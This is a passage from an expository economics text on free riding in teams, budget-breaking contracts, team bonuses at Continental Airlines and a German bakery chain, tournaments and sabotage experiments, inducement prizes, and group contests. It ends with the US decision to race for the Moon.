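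This argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. A rule could instead cut pay suddenly, such as by imposing a heavy fine whenever output is below 4, but this fails too. Suppose one partner cuts their effort from 1 to 0.9. Output falls to 3.9 and the partner saves 0.095 in effort (0.5 − 0.405). To deter this, the partner's pay must fall by at least 0.095. But any of the four could have caused the drop, and pay can depend only on total output, so all four must lose at least 0.095 each, or 0.38 in all. Output has fallen by only 0.1, so if the team always shares out everything it makes, at least one partner must lose less than 0.095 and will gain by slacking.

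Fines can't make up the difference, because any fine paid within the team goes to a teammate. The theorem holds for the same reason as the Green–Laffont result on honest reports, where the tax also had to leave the group.

The proof assumes that the partners value money in proportion to its amount, so they don't mind risk. It also assumes that output depends only on effort, not luck, and that a small increase in anyone's effort raises output a little.

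### An outsider who keeps the money

The theorem no longer applies if the partners bring in a budget breaker. For example, an outsider could take the output, pay each partner 1 if it reaches 4, and pay nothing if it falls short. A partner who expects the other three to put in 1 each ends with 0.5 by doing the same. Putting in any less loses the whole payment, so the partner's best alternative is to put in nothing and end with 0. Full effort is now an equilibrium, and the outsider breaks even, paying out the 4 that the team produced.

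Zero effort is also an equilibrium, because if the other three do nothing, a partner would have to produce all 4 alone, at a cost of 8 for a payment of 1. Other equilibria are lopsided. Three partners can put in 1.33 each, at a cost of 0.89 each, while the fourth puts in nothing and still collects 1. The three who work end with 0.11 each, but any of them who stopped would end with 0.

Like a plain assurance contract, the scheme therefore works only if people expect it to. Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, reviews schemes in which regulators reward or penalise a whole group, for instance by closing a fishery when the fleet catches too much. Segerson concludes that relations inside the group probably matter most when the scheme has a threshold, since members must then coordinate to reach the good outcome.

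Another scheme gets rid of the bad equilibria. The outsider pays *every* partner the full value of the output and charges each a fixed 3. Each partner now receives the full value of any extra output their effort produces, so an effort of 1 is best whatever the others do. At an output of 4 each partner gets 1, as before. Taxing every farmer along a river on the river's total pollution uses the same principle and suits cases where nobody can measure what runs off each farm. However, the partners have to accept a large risk, because each would owe 3 if output were 0.

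Ten years before Holmstrom, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that a team needs an owner to watch the workers. Holmstrom gave the owner a different job, running pay schemes that don't balance the budget. He thought this gave firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships. A shareholder or a public agency such as NASA can do this job.

### Bribes, collusion and bad luck

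An outsider who keeps the output when the team misses its target has an incentive to make the team miss it. In the threshold scheme, the outsider could secretly offer one partner 0.6 to do nothing. Output would be 3, and the outsider would keep 2.4 after paying the bribe. The bribed partner would end with 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the other three would each have wasted 0.5 of effort. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes the same danger with a manager whom a team hires to collect its penalties.

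The partners can also collude against the outsider. Under the scheme that pays each of them the full output less 3, they could all agree to put in 4 units of effort. Output would be 16 and each would receive 13, which leaves 5 after the cost of the effort. The outsider would pay the four partners a total of 52 for output worth 16.

Without the outsider, the partners can't credibly promise to destroy the output if it falls short. Once they have produced 3.9, they would all rather share it than throw it away, and they know this beforehand.

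Now suppose accidents keep output below 4 one time in ten even when everybody works. The partners still gain on average, since they receive 0.9 for effort that costs 0.5. But one time in ten they work for nothing, and partners who dislike risk will want extra pay for that.

Rasmusen turned this dislike of risk to the team's advantage. If members are risk-averse enough, or can lose enough, a team can reach the optimum without an outsider by threatening itself with a lottery. Suppose one of the four partners does nothing, so that output is 3, and nobody can lose more than 1. Rasmusen describes two extreme lotteries:

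| | Who loses 1 | What the others get | Average per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat | One partner, drawn at random | 1.33 each | 0.75 |
| Massacre | Three partners, drawn at random | 6 for the one who is spared | 0.75 |

The team shares out exactly 3 either way. A partner who cares only about the average payoff would slack, because an average of 0.75 without effort is better than the 0.5 left after working, so Holmstrom's theorem still holds for such partners. A cautious partner may prefer the certain 0.5. The massacre is the riskier gamble, and Rasmusen proves that if any budget-balanced contract can achieve the optimum, the massacre can.

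If everyone works, the lottery never takes place, as long as luck plays no part in the result. Rasmusen calls this condition a major weakness of the model, because with accidents the massacre would often punish people who had worked hard. After a bad result, every partner would also gain by calling off the lottery before the draw, so the team has to draw at once, or even before it learns the result. Few real firms would adopt such a contract, but it shows that the theorem depends on how people feel about risk.

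### Why a simple share can be the safer choice

Both the threshold scheme and the lotteries require somebody to know the efficient output in advance. Suppose the outsider sets the target at 4, believing that a unit of effort adds 1 to output, but the true figure is different. The table compares the best equilibrium under the threshold scheme with the outcome under equal sharing.

| Output per unit of effort | Largest possible surplus | Surplus with a target of 4 | Surplus with equal shares |
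|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.78 | 7.88 |

When the work is harder than expected, the target is out of reach and everybody gives up. When it is easier, the partners stop as soon as they reach the target of 4. Equal sharing gets only 44% of the largest possible surplus in every row, but nobody has to know how productive the team is to use it.

Dai and Toikka (2017), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, prove a more general result for a designer who knows only some of the actions the members can take and judges each contract by the worst outcome consistent with that knowledge. Among contracts that share out the whole output, one that gives each member a fixed percentage guarantees the best result. If an owner keeps the remainder, a linear contract also guarantees the owner the most profit.

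Under any other kind of contract, a member may find an action that raises their own pay at a teammate's or the owner's expense, and output can collapse if all the members do this. Fixed percentages prevent it because everyone's pay rises and falls together. Dai and Toikka suggest this is one reason partnerships commonly use simple profit-sharing even when they have information about each partner's work. Their guarantee can still be zero if free riding is severe, so only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming. They also assume that when there are several equilibria, the members settle on the best one for the designer.

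### A bonus for 35,000 people

In 1994 Continental Airlines had the worst average punctuality ranking of the ten airlines that reported to the US Department of Transportation. From February 1995 it promised its 35,000 hourly employees $65 each for every month in which it ranked in the top five. The scheme should have been hopeless, because each employee would receive so little of the gain from their own effort. A gate agent who raised the chance of a bonus by a whole percentage point would add about $22,750 to the workforce's expected pay, but only 65 cents to their own.

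Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless concluded that the bonus scheme had raised performance. In the 2000 working-paper version, they compared the change in performance at airports where workers were eligible for the bonus with the change at airports where they weren't. The comparison matters because Continental also lengthened the time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport during the same period, as Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011) note in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*. Employees earned the bonus in 10 of the first 12 months. By the end of 2000 the airline had paid out $157 million, according to Breaking Travel News' *Continental airlines ranked No. 1 for on-time performance in 2000*.

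Better evidence that individuals responded comes from flights that were about to be counted as late. The government counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule, so cutting a delay from 15 minutes to 14 improves an airline's ranking, while cutting one from 40 minutes to 30 does not. Forbes and colleagues used each plane's touchdown time to estimate how late it would reach the gate. In the first three years of Continental's scheme, the recorded time from touchdown to gate was about 13% shorter for planes expected to be 15 to 16 minutes late than for planes expected to be less than 10 minutes late. Part of this difference came from real hurrying and part from false reporting. The pattern was similar at TWA, which copied the scheme in 1996.

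Airlines without a bonus show no such pattern. Neither do American, US Airways and United, which introduced bonuses between 2003 and 2009. They paid only for first place or, in some cases, second, and by then the ranking covered 17 or more airlines. In the first year, staff at American and US Airways earned no bonus, and staff at United earned one. Ground crews seem to have responded to a company-wide bonus when they had a realistic chance of getting it. The pattern shows where staff chose to hurry, but not how much of Continental's overall improvement the bonus caused.

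### A randomised trial in 193 bakeries

*Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment at a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The chain was losing customers to discount supermarkets. Its sales assistants had always received a fixed hourly wage. Some managers had considered a team bonus but rejected it because they expected people to free ride.

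According to the 2015 working-paper version, the researchers ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired shops next to each other in the ranking and randomly chose one of each pair for the bonus, so 97 shops had the bonus and 96 did not. From April to June 2014, a shop in the bonus group received €100 if it met its monthly sales target. Each further percentage point added €50, up to €300, and the staff divided the money by hours worked. The managers called the scheme a "pilot", and the staff did not know they were in an experiment.

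Sales and customer numbers both rose by about 3% compared with the other shops. Wages rose by 2.2%. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of operating profit, counting the extra bonuses that supervisors and managers earned under their existing schemes. After €25,000 of set-up costs, the chain was about €45,700 better off over the three months. It then gave the bonus to every shop, and the shops that had gone without caught up.

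The staff seem to have served people faster, so fewer left the queue for a competitor. They did not sell more to each customer. Assistants described how one person could work the till while another handed over the goods, or how a quiet shift could bake bread and make sandwiches for the busy one after it. The gain was 5.5% in towns of more than 60,000 people, 3.8% in mid-sized towns and nothing in villages, where there was little extra trade to win. Shops that had often missed their targets improved more than those that usually met them.

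Matthias Heinz, one of the researchers, also credits the way the chain explained the scheme. In the AEA's *Ensuring that everybody wins* (2017), he warns that a bonus does not work at all if people don't understand it. The leaflets described a 1% rise in a medium-sized shop's sales as an extra ten rolls, two loaves, two sandwiches and four cups of coffee a day.

### Why free riding did less damage than expected

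Part of the answer is that the theory predicts some effort from a team bonus, though less than the group optimum. Holmstrom's theorem compares sharing with that optimum, whereas the bakery trial compared a bonus with a fixed wage. In the four-partner example, a fixed wage produces no effort, equal shares produce 0.25, and the optimum is 1. Free riding accounts for the gap between 0.25 and 1, which a trial like this can't measure. An extra percentage point of sales was worth about €270 a month to an average bakery and €50 to its team, so each of the five eligible employees got about €10, which is a weak incentive but a stronger one than a fixed wage provides.

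This explanation works for teams of five, but not for Continental, where each worker made all of their own effort and received one part in 35,000 of the resulting reward. Knez and Simester point instead to *mutual monitoring*. Continental's staff worked in small, autonomous groups, where colleagues could see who was holding up a flight. People who work together every week can also penalise each other informally, as in a repeated game.

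The evidence for peer pressure is weaker in the bakeries. About 30% of the staff were "mini-jobbers", who could earn up to €450 a month tax-free and would have lost money by going over the limit, so the chain left them out of the scheme. Friebel and colleagues found that the bonus had no effect in the half of shops where mini-jobbers did the largest share of the work. Staff who could earn the bonus evidently did not get their colleagues to work harder.

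The bakeries suggest that each person's effort made the others' more useful. In an extreme case, the four partners' output is four times the lowest of their efforts, so under equal sharing each partner's pay equals the lowest effort. If the other three put in 1, a partner who drops to 0.9 loses 0.1 in pay and saves 0.095 in effort, so working fully is best. The group optimum is then an equilibrium, even though the partners share the whole output and there is no outsider. Holmstrom's theorem does not apply, because one partner's extra effort does not raise output unless the others match it.

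The same example accounts for the mini-jobbers, because if one partner puts in 0.2 whatever happens, nobody else has a reason to put in more. A familiar flaw of the example is that any common level of effort between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, including a very low one. Real shops lie between this case and the one in which efforts add up. Consistent with this, the bonus worked at least as well in the larger shops as in the smaller ones, although the same money was split among more people.

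### Other trials

Bonuses can also raise performance on work less routine than serving bread, even in teams with strong motivation of their own. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks* reports this result from field experiments in which more than 5,000 participants had to think their way through a problem.

In *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested team pay in a setting where theory says it is least likely to work. Members worked separately, and the experimenters could see what each had done, so they could have paid everyone by the piece. Equal sharing still led to higher team output than individual piece rates or winner-take-all pay. This is hard to explain if members are selfish and their efforts simply add up. Free riding is a real problem with team pay, but these results suggest that sharing also motivates people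 in ways that the simple model leaves out.

A bonus for cooperating might also backfire if people take it as a sign that many of their colleagues don't cooperate, a worry that Deversi and Spantig (2026) discuss in *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments*. People who cooperate more when others do might then contribute less.

Team pay can also change who works with whom. The bakery chain's head office assigned staff to shops, so the trial could not detect this. In *Team Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2013) studied a firm where workers chose their own teammates, and found that stronger incentives led people to team up with others of similar ability instead of with their friends. Publishing a ranking of the teams cut average productivity by 14%, while a tournament with prizes raised it by 24%.

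## Tournaments, prizes and competition between groups

A *tournament*, like the one Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul studied, pays people by rank rather than output. In a *group contest*, groups compete for a prize and their members contribute individually. People work harder in both because somebody else might win. The public gains if the work is worth having, but rivals may also duplicate or damage each other's work, or spend heavily on things that only help them win.

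### Effort and the gap between prizes

Economists usually start from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Suppose Fay and Gus work for the same employer. Each produces their effort plus luck, which is equally likely to take any value between −1 and +1. An effort of *e* costs *e*²/2, as it did for the four partners, so the best effort is again 1. The employer pays one sum to whoever produces more and a smaller sum to the other.

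Effort matters to Fay only because it improves her chance of winning. If she and Gus work equally hard, each wins half the time, and 0.1 more effort raises her chance to about 55%. What she gains from a little more effort is that rise in her chance multiplied by the gap between the prizes. She stops when the gain equals the cost:

(winner's prize − loser's prize) × (rise in the chance of winning per unit of effort) = cost of one more unit of effort.

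Here each extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 0.5, and at an effort of 1 another unit costs 1, so the gap between the prizes has to be 2. Fay and Gus together produce 2 on average, so an employer who breaks even pays the winner 2 and the loser nothing. After the cost of effort, each keeps 0.5 on average, the same as if the employer had paid them 1 per unit produced. Raising both prizes equally makes the job more attractive but does not change how hard anyone works.

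When luck matters more, the gap between the prizes has to be larger. If luck ranges from −2 to +2, effort shifts the odds half as much, so the gap must be 4. The winner gets 3 and the loser pays 1. Lazear and Rosen describe such prizes as a worker's expected output plus or minus an entrance fee, which each worker stakes on a fair gamble.

A contest can also fail because luck plays too small a part. If luck ranges only from −0.1 to +0.1, the formula gives a gap of 0.2, with prizes of 1.1 and 0.9. But Fay could do nothing, lose for certain and collect 0.9, more than the 0.5 she keeps by working. Lazear and Rosen conclude that contests are feasible only if chance is a significant factor.

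### When paying by rank beats paying by output

If workers don't mind risk, paying them for output and awarding prizes for rank lead to the same effort, so the employer can choose whichever is easier to run. A salesperson's output is easy to count, and firms commonly pay sales staff by what they sell. It is much harder to measure what each candidate for chief executive would add to a company's profits, but a board can judge which of several vice-presidents has done best. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion, even though the person's skills are the same as the day before. In their account, the higher salary is a prize that keeps people in the junior posts working.

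Paying by rank also removes the effect of luck that the contestants share. If a bad year cuts Fay's and Gus's sales equally, pay by output falls for both, but their ranking stays the same. Their ranking also stays the same if a supervisor marks everyone too harshly. But Fay's rank depends on Gus's own luck as well as hers, so a tournament exposes her to less noise than pay by output only if the shared luck varies more than one worker's own luck does.

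Tournaments have a further advantage for workers who distrust their employer. The employer pays the same total whoever wins, so it saves nothing by understating what people produced. By contrast, an outsider who keeps a team's output when it misses a target gains from the failure.

One weakness of tournaments is that contestants can collude. Fay and Gus could agree to do nothing and would then get 1 each on average, twice what they keep by working. Lazear and Rosen rule this out by assuming that contestants can't communicate, which is more plausible for strangers than for colleagues. Tournaments are also risky for workers, because they pay either a high amount or a low one. In Lazear and Rosen's illustrative calculations, workers with 100 of other income preferred a tournament unless the variance of luck was about 3 or more, while those with 25 preferred it only when the variance was below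 about 0.2.

Unequal ability weakens everybody's incentive. Suppose effort costs Gus twice as much as it costs Fay, so that his best effort is 0.5 and hers is still 1. With the prize gap at 2, she puts in 0.8 and he puts in 0.4. Fay can relax because she is ahead, and Gus has less reason to push because he will probably lose. Giving Gus a head start of 0.5 makes the contest even, and both then choose their best effort. An employer can do this only if it knows who is better. If it doesn't, weaker workers will try to enter the contests meant for stronger ones, where the prizes are higher, so Lazear and Rosen expect firms to sort people by credentials and past results instead.

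### Sabotage

Making a rival's work worse improves a contestant's rank just as much as doing better work. People who sabotage colleagues hide it, so field evidence is scarce. Harbring and Irlenbusch therefore ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009; journal version 2011). They put 336 students into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each group, one student acted as the employer and set the total wage bill and the gap between the winner's prize and the two equal losers' prizes. The other three then chose their levels of effort and sabotage. Each unit of sabotage took one unit off each rival's output, and sabotage cost more than effort, to reflect the trouble of hiding it.

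In theory, a wider prize gap raises both effort and sabotage. At the widest gap, 192, each worker should put in 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage. Each worker has two saboteurs, who together should destroy 32 of the 56 units and leave 24. The proportion is the same at every gap, so in theory sabotage destroys four-sevenths of the extra effort the tournament produces.

The students responded to the gap less than half as strongly as predicted, though sabotage came closer to the prediction than effort did. Each extra unit of gap raised effort by 0.11 and sabotage by 0.041, so sabotage cancelled out about three-quarters of the added effort. The table shows the averages for fixed wages and for tournaments in three versions of the experiment.

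| Version | Pay | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Fixed wage | 24.9 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| Neutral wording | Tournament | 37.9 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Instructions say "sabotage" | Fixed wage | 22.2 | 2.3 | 17.6 |
| Instructions say "sabotage" | Tournament | 39.4 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| All four can send messages | Fixed wage | 35.5 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| All four can send messages | Tournament | 46.8 | 8.2 | 30.4 |

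With neutral wording, the tournament raised effort by 13 units but output by only 2.4. Using the word "sabotage" reduced sabotage somewhat, and allowing messages helped far more. Groups that could talk often settled on a high fixed wage in return for hard work, and their employers chose fixed wages 60% of the time, against 29% without messages. The benefit of talking depended on the groups staying together, since it disappeared in the last round. A larger wage bill also raised effort without raising sabotage, probably because working harder both repaid the employer and improved the worker's chance of winning.

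The students' employers chose the pay scheme, so the contracts in the rows weren't randomly assigned. Still, the pattern resembles one from professional football. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied a rule change that increased the reward for winning and found tentative signs that teams used more forwards and took more shots, but also used more defenders and collected more yellow cards.

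### Inducement prizes and duplicated effort

An *inducement prize* is a tournament open to anyone, in which a sponsor promises money to whoever first reaches a stated goal. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft above 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne, built by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan's company and funded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, won it in October 2004. By the organisers' count, the 26 teams that entered had spent more than $100 million between them.

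The $10 million prize probably did not draw out the whole $100 million that the teams spent, although the sponsor might seem to have got a tenfold return. In the simplest model of such a race, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, 26 identical entrants would together spend 25/26 of the prize, or about $9.6 million. Real people spend more than this model predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that the median excess across laboratory contests was 72%. Adding 72% gives only about $16.5 million, so most of the $100 million must have had other motives, such as publicity, a future business in space tourism or the pleasure of building rockets. Some teams might have spent their money without a prize.

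A sponsor who offers a prize doesn't have to guess which design will work and pays nothing for failed attempts. The entrants bear those costs, and some of them pay for work that others have already done. Suppose success is worth $100 million to the public, and each team spends $4 million and has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first.

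| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total spending ($ million) | Expected value minus spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 83% | 32 | 51 |
| 24 | 99.5% | 96 | 3.5 |

In this example, the best number of teams is eight, because up to that point the extra chance of success is worth more than each added team's costs. The same reasoning supports paying two companies to develop competing lunar landers, as NASA has done. A prize of $100 million, the full value of success, would attract 24 teams, and their costs would use up nearly all the gain. This happens because each new team considers its own chance of coming first and ignores how much it lowers everyone else's. A prize of $40 million would attract eight teams, so a generous prize can be worse than a modest one. But to set the right amount, the sponsor must know roughly what the work costs and how likely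 it is to succeed, and sponsors often choose prizes to avoid having to know this.

### Two groups play the token game

Rivalry between groups can also counter free riding within them. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) point out in *Between-group competition and human cooperation* that competition between groups can reduce or cancel what individuals lose by cooperating.

Suppose two groups of four play the token game. The group with the larger pot wins a prize worth *P* to each of its members, and if the pots are equal each player gets half of *P*. When all eight players contribute everything, each gets 32 from the tokens plus half of *P*. A player who instead keeps all 20 tokens gets 44 from the tokens, a gain of 12, but the group loses the contest and the player loses half of *P*. Full contribution by all is therefore an equilibrium if the prize is worth at least 24 to each winner. Holding back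 only one token would gain the player just 0.6 and would also lose the contest.

Everyone contributing all their tokens is also the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If the pots are equal and somebody has a token left, adding it costs that player 0.6 and wins the whole prize. If one pot is larger, members of the losing group do best to take their tokens back. The winners can then cut their pot to one token, which one member of the losing group could beat by contributing two.

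A reward for reaching a fixed target, such as 12 for each member if their group puts in all 80 tokens, has the same two drawbacks as the threshold scheme for the four partners. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, and somebody has to know what the group can achieve. When groups compete, the rival's performance sets the target, so nobody has to know this in advance.

### Who pays for the prize?

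At the minimum of 24 tokens per winner, the prize costs 96 tokens a round. Full contribution raises the eight players' earnings from the tokens by 12 each, which also totals 96. An outside sponsor therefore pays as much as the contest adds to those earnings, and gets nothing back unless it values the groups' output for its own sake.

The players could fund the prize themselves. If each pays 12 before the game starts, each ends with 32 + 12 − 12 = 32, compared with 20 if there is no contest and nobody contributes. The fee is the same whatever players do with their tokens, so it doesn't change their incentives. The result is the same as if each loser paid 12 to a winner.

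Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to a single team, whose fines can only go to its own members. With two teams, one team's fine can go to the other, which acts as the budget breaker, and payments across both still sum to zero.

*A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes a competition between groups that makes contributing a dominant strategy. The group that contributes least pays the group that contributes most, in proportion to the difference between them. Suppose the payment in the token game is 2.8 per token of difference, split equally within each group. Contributing one more token then brings a player 0.4 from the pot and 0.7 from the payment, 1.1 in all, whatever anyone else does. If both groups contribute everything, neither pays. In a laboratory test, contributions came close to the optimum when the payment was large enough.

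The groups need to be evenly matched, though. If the members of one group have only 10 tokens each and everybody contributes everything, that group is 40 tokens behind and owes 112. Its members each get 16 from their pot and pay 28, which leaves them 12 in debt, whereas staying out would have left them with 10. They still have an incentive to contribute once they are in the scheme, but they would have no reason to agree to it.

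### What happens when the work is useful

Ido Erev, Gary Bornstein and Roni Galili tested competition between groups in an orange grove. In *Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (1993), people picked fruit in groups of four. When the four shared their pay equally, they picked about 30% less than when each was paid for their own oranges. Splitting each four into two pairs that competed for a bonus removed the loss. In *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (1994), Bornstein and Erev review this line of work and report that part of the increase comes from people trying harder when they have an opponent, even allowing for the change in payoffs.

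How the winners share the prize makes a large difference. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, had 48 students play 80 rounds in groups of four, which a computer reshuffled each round. Each student had 50 tokens, and every token put into the group's pot paid half a token to each member. In two of the three versions, pairs of groups competed for 208 tokens supplied by the experimenters. A group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' total contributions, so the group that contributed more could still lose.

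| Version | Predicted contribution | Observed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | 0 | About half at first, then falling towards 0 |
| Winners share the prize equally | 6.5 | About half at first, about 21 in the last 20 rounds |
| Winners share in proportion to contributions | 45.5 | About 40 on average throughout |

With equal shares, each member of the winning group gets 52. If everyone gives 6.5 tokens, giving one more costs a member a net 0.5 and raises the group's chance of winning by just under one percentage point, which is also worth 0.5. The predicted contribution is therefore 6.5 tokens. The prize is a collective good within the winning group, and members free ride on it. Proportional shares make members compete with each other for the prize as well, and the predicted contribution is seven times as high.

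Equal sharing still led to more than three times the predicted contribution. It is less clear whether either contest was worth its prize. Each token in a pot produced two for the group, a net gain of one. Compared with groups that put in nothing, eight players giving 40 each gain 320 in total, well above the prize of 208, while eight giving 21 each gain 168. Proportional sharing also requires somebody to observe what each member contributed, and a manager who can do that could pay people for their contributions directly. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport add that the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, because they reshuffled the groups and so have only one independent observation of each version.

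Other evidence suggests that a rival may not be essential. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* compared contests with fixed thresholds that each group had to reach on its own, and found the thresholds just as effective. Lazear and Rosen's theory likewise implies that a well-chosen standard gives the same incentive as an opponent. If so, a rival is most useful where nobody knows what standard to set.

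### When contributions only buy victory

So far each token has produced something for the group as well as improving its chance of winning. In some contests, spending only affects who wins. Two companies lobbying for the same contract, for example, may spend as much as they like without making anything that anybody else wants. Suppose the tokens in the two groups' pots pay nothing and only decide who wins. Keeping 20 tokens is now worth 20, so the prize has to be worth 40 to each winner for full contribution to be an equilibrium. The table shows what each player ends with at a prize of 40, in the ordinary token game and in this one.

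| | All eight contribute everything | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Each token pays 0.4 to every member of the group | 52 | 40 |
| Tokens only help to win | 20 | 40 |

Both games end in a tie, just as they would have if nobody had contributed. Competing leaves the players better off in the ordinary game, but in the other it wastes 160 of their tokens. In that game the two groups would gain by agreeing to stop competing, although each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

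Free riding does some good here. In the lottery version, suppose the prize is worth 100 to each member of the winning side. If each side spends 25 in total, one more token raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 to the person who spends it. Each side therefore stops at 25, whether it has one member or four. If two groups of four each acted as a single unit, they would count the gain to all their members and spend 100 each. Free riding within the groups saves 150 tokens in total, which would not have changed either side's chance of winning.

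Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, tested the prediction that a group spends no more than an individual. Individuals and groups both spent more than the equilibrium amount, and groups spent substantially more than individuals. Groups spent more still when members could punish each other. Peer punishment often benefits the whole group in the ordinary token game by raising contributions, but in a contest over a fixed prize it leads each group to waste more.

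Sheremeta (2018), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, found that almost every experimental study of group contests reports significant overspending compared with theory. Likely reasons include errors in working out the best choice and the pleasure of winning, which would benefit players even if it earned them nothing. Modak Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reexamine pooled data from 30 experiments on lottery-type contests, in which overspending rises with the number of contestants. It also rises with the players' budgets up to a point and then falls.

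These results all come from laboratory games with small stakes. A firm that regularly overspent on contests would eventually run out of money, but a government or a rich sponsor might take much longer to run out, or never do so.

### When rivalry helps everyone else

For the wider society, the most important condition is that even the losing side's effort produces something useful, as it does when pairs compete to pick oranges. Where the effort is useless to others, a limit on spending helps. If each of the eight players could spend at most 5 tokens on winning, the groups would waste 40 tokens instead of 160, and each group would still win half the time. In a contest that produces something useful, the same limit would reduce output.

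It must also be harder for rivals to damage each other than to do better themselves. In the ordinary token game with a prize of 24, suppose all eight players contribute everything and a token can be spent on attacking the rival's pot. If it destroys one token, a player who moves a token from the pot to an attack leaves the contest tied and loses 0.4. If it destroys two, the player's group wins 79 to 78, and the player gains 12 from the prize for the same loss of 0.4, so full contribution is no longer an equilibrium. A designer can prevent this by keeping rivals out of each other's work, penalising attacks, or shrinking the prize so that an attack gains less, but a smaller prize also weakens the reason to contribute.

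Contestants need to trust that the prize will still be there at the end, because they spend their money long before anyone wins. Suppose the eight teams attracted by the $40 million prize came to see a 30% chance that the sponsor would withdraw it. The prize would then be worth an average of $28 million to them, enough to attract only four teams, and the chance of success would fall from 83% to 59%. A sponsor may be tempted to withdraw once the teams have done the work, so an ordinary promise may not reassure them. The X Prize organisers announced their competition before they had the $10 million. They later bought an insurance policy that would pay the winner if somebody succeeded by the end of 2004, and SpaceShipOne did so with less than three months left. No insurer guarantees the prize in a race between governments, such as the Moon race, and much of the prize's value can disappear as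 soon as one side wins or the other gives up.

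## The Moon race and the coalition behind Apollo

The prize in the Moon race was national prestige. Every American would share in it, including those who thought the race a waste of money, so within the United States it was a collective good. Taxation dealt with free riding by ordinary citizens. But a president, more than 500 members of Congress and several rival agencies still had to agree every year to spend the taxes on the Moon, and each had other uses for the money. NASA, the civilian space agency that Congress created in 1958, had to give enough of them their own reasons to support Apollo.

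### Choosing a race the United States could win

The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. Two months later the first American attempt to match it failed on live television. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, President Kennedy discussed a Moon landing with James Webb, the head of NASA, two days after Gagarin's flight, but put off a decision because Webb expected a landing to cost more than $20 billion. Within a week a CIA-trained force of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and was defeated.

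On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, to review the space programme. In the *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy named four possible projects and asked whether any other promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about costs, working hours and rocket fuels, but not about science.

The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, gave his odds on all four projects nine days later, in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961):

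| Project | American chance of being first | Von Braun's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A crewed laboratory in orbit | Not good | The Soviet Union could launch one that year, the United States not before 1964 |
| A radio transmitter on the Moon | "Sporting" | The Soviet rocket could do it at any time; NASA planned to try in early 1962 |
| A crew around the Moon | "Sporting" | The Soviet Union could send one man in 1962 or 1963 if it gave up some safety features; NASA could send three in 1965 or 1966 |
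| A crew landed and brought home | "Excellent" | It needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet one, and probably neither side had it |

The hardest project gave the United States the best odds because neither side had a rocket that could do it, which made most of the Soviet lead irrelevant. This worked much like a head start for the weaker contestant in a tournament. Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, similarly doubted in his *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that the Soviet Union was far ahead on a crewed landing, and he gave 1967 as a possible date for one.

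Johnson had reached the same conclusion by 28 April, when he sent Kennedy his *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961). He also canvassed senators, businessmen, aerospace executives and the Air Force. Most were in favour, though some of them stood to gain from a larger programme. Senator Robert Kerr reassured doubtful colleagues by vouching for Webb, who had worked for Kerr's companies in the 1950s. Johnson asked those who hesitated whether they wanted "a second-rate nation" or would rather "spend a little money".

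A Moon landing also suited a contest because anybody could tell who had won. Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried about what the "uncommitted countries" would conclude from Soviet successes. People there could understand a Moon landing without the expertise needed to compare missile guidance systems. A White House file from that spring, now in the JFK Library, includes a government study of how people abroad had reacted to Gagarin's flight.

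On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress for a landing "before this decade is out". Without a deadline, NASA could have reported progress indefinitely and never failed. The deadline also meant that the agency could still fail if the Soviet Union dropped out. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* recounts that NASA's leaders had advised against a strict 1967 deadline. Kennedy's wording gave them two more years.

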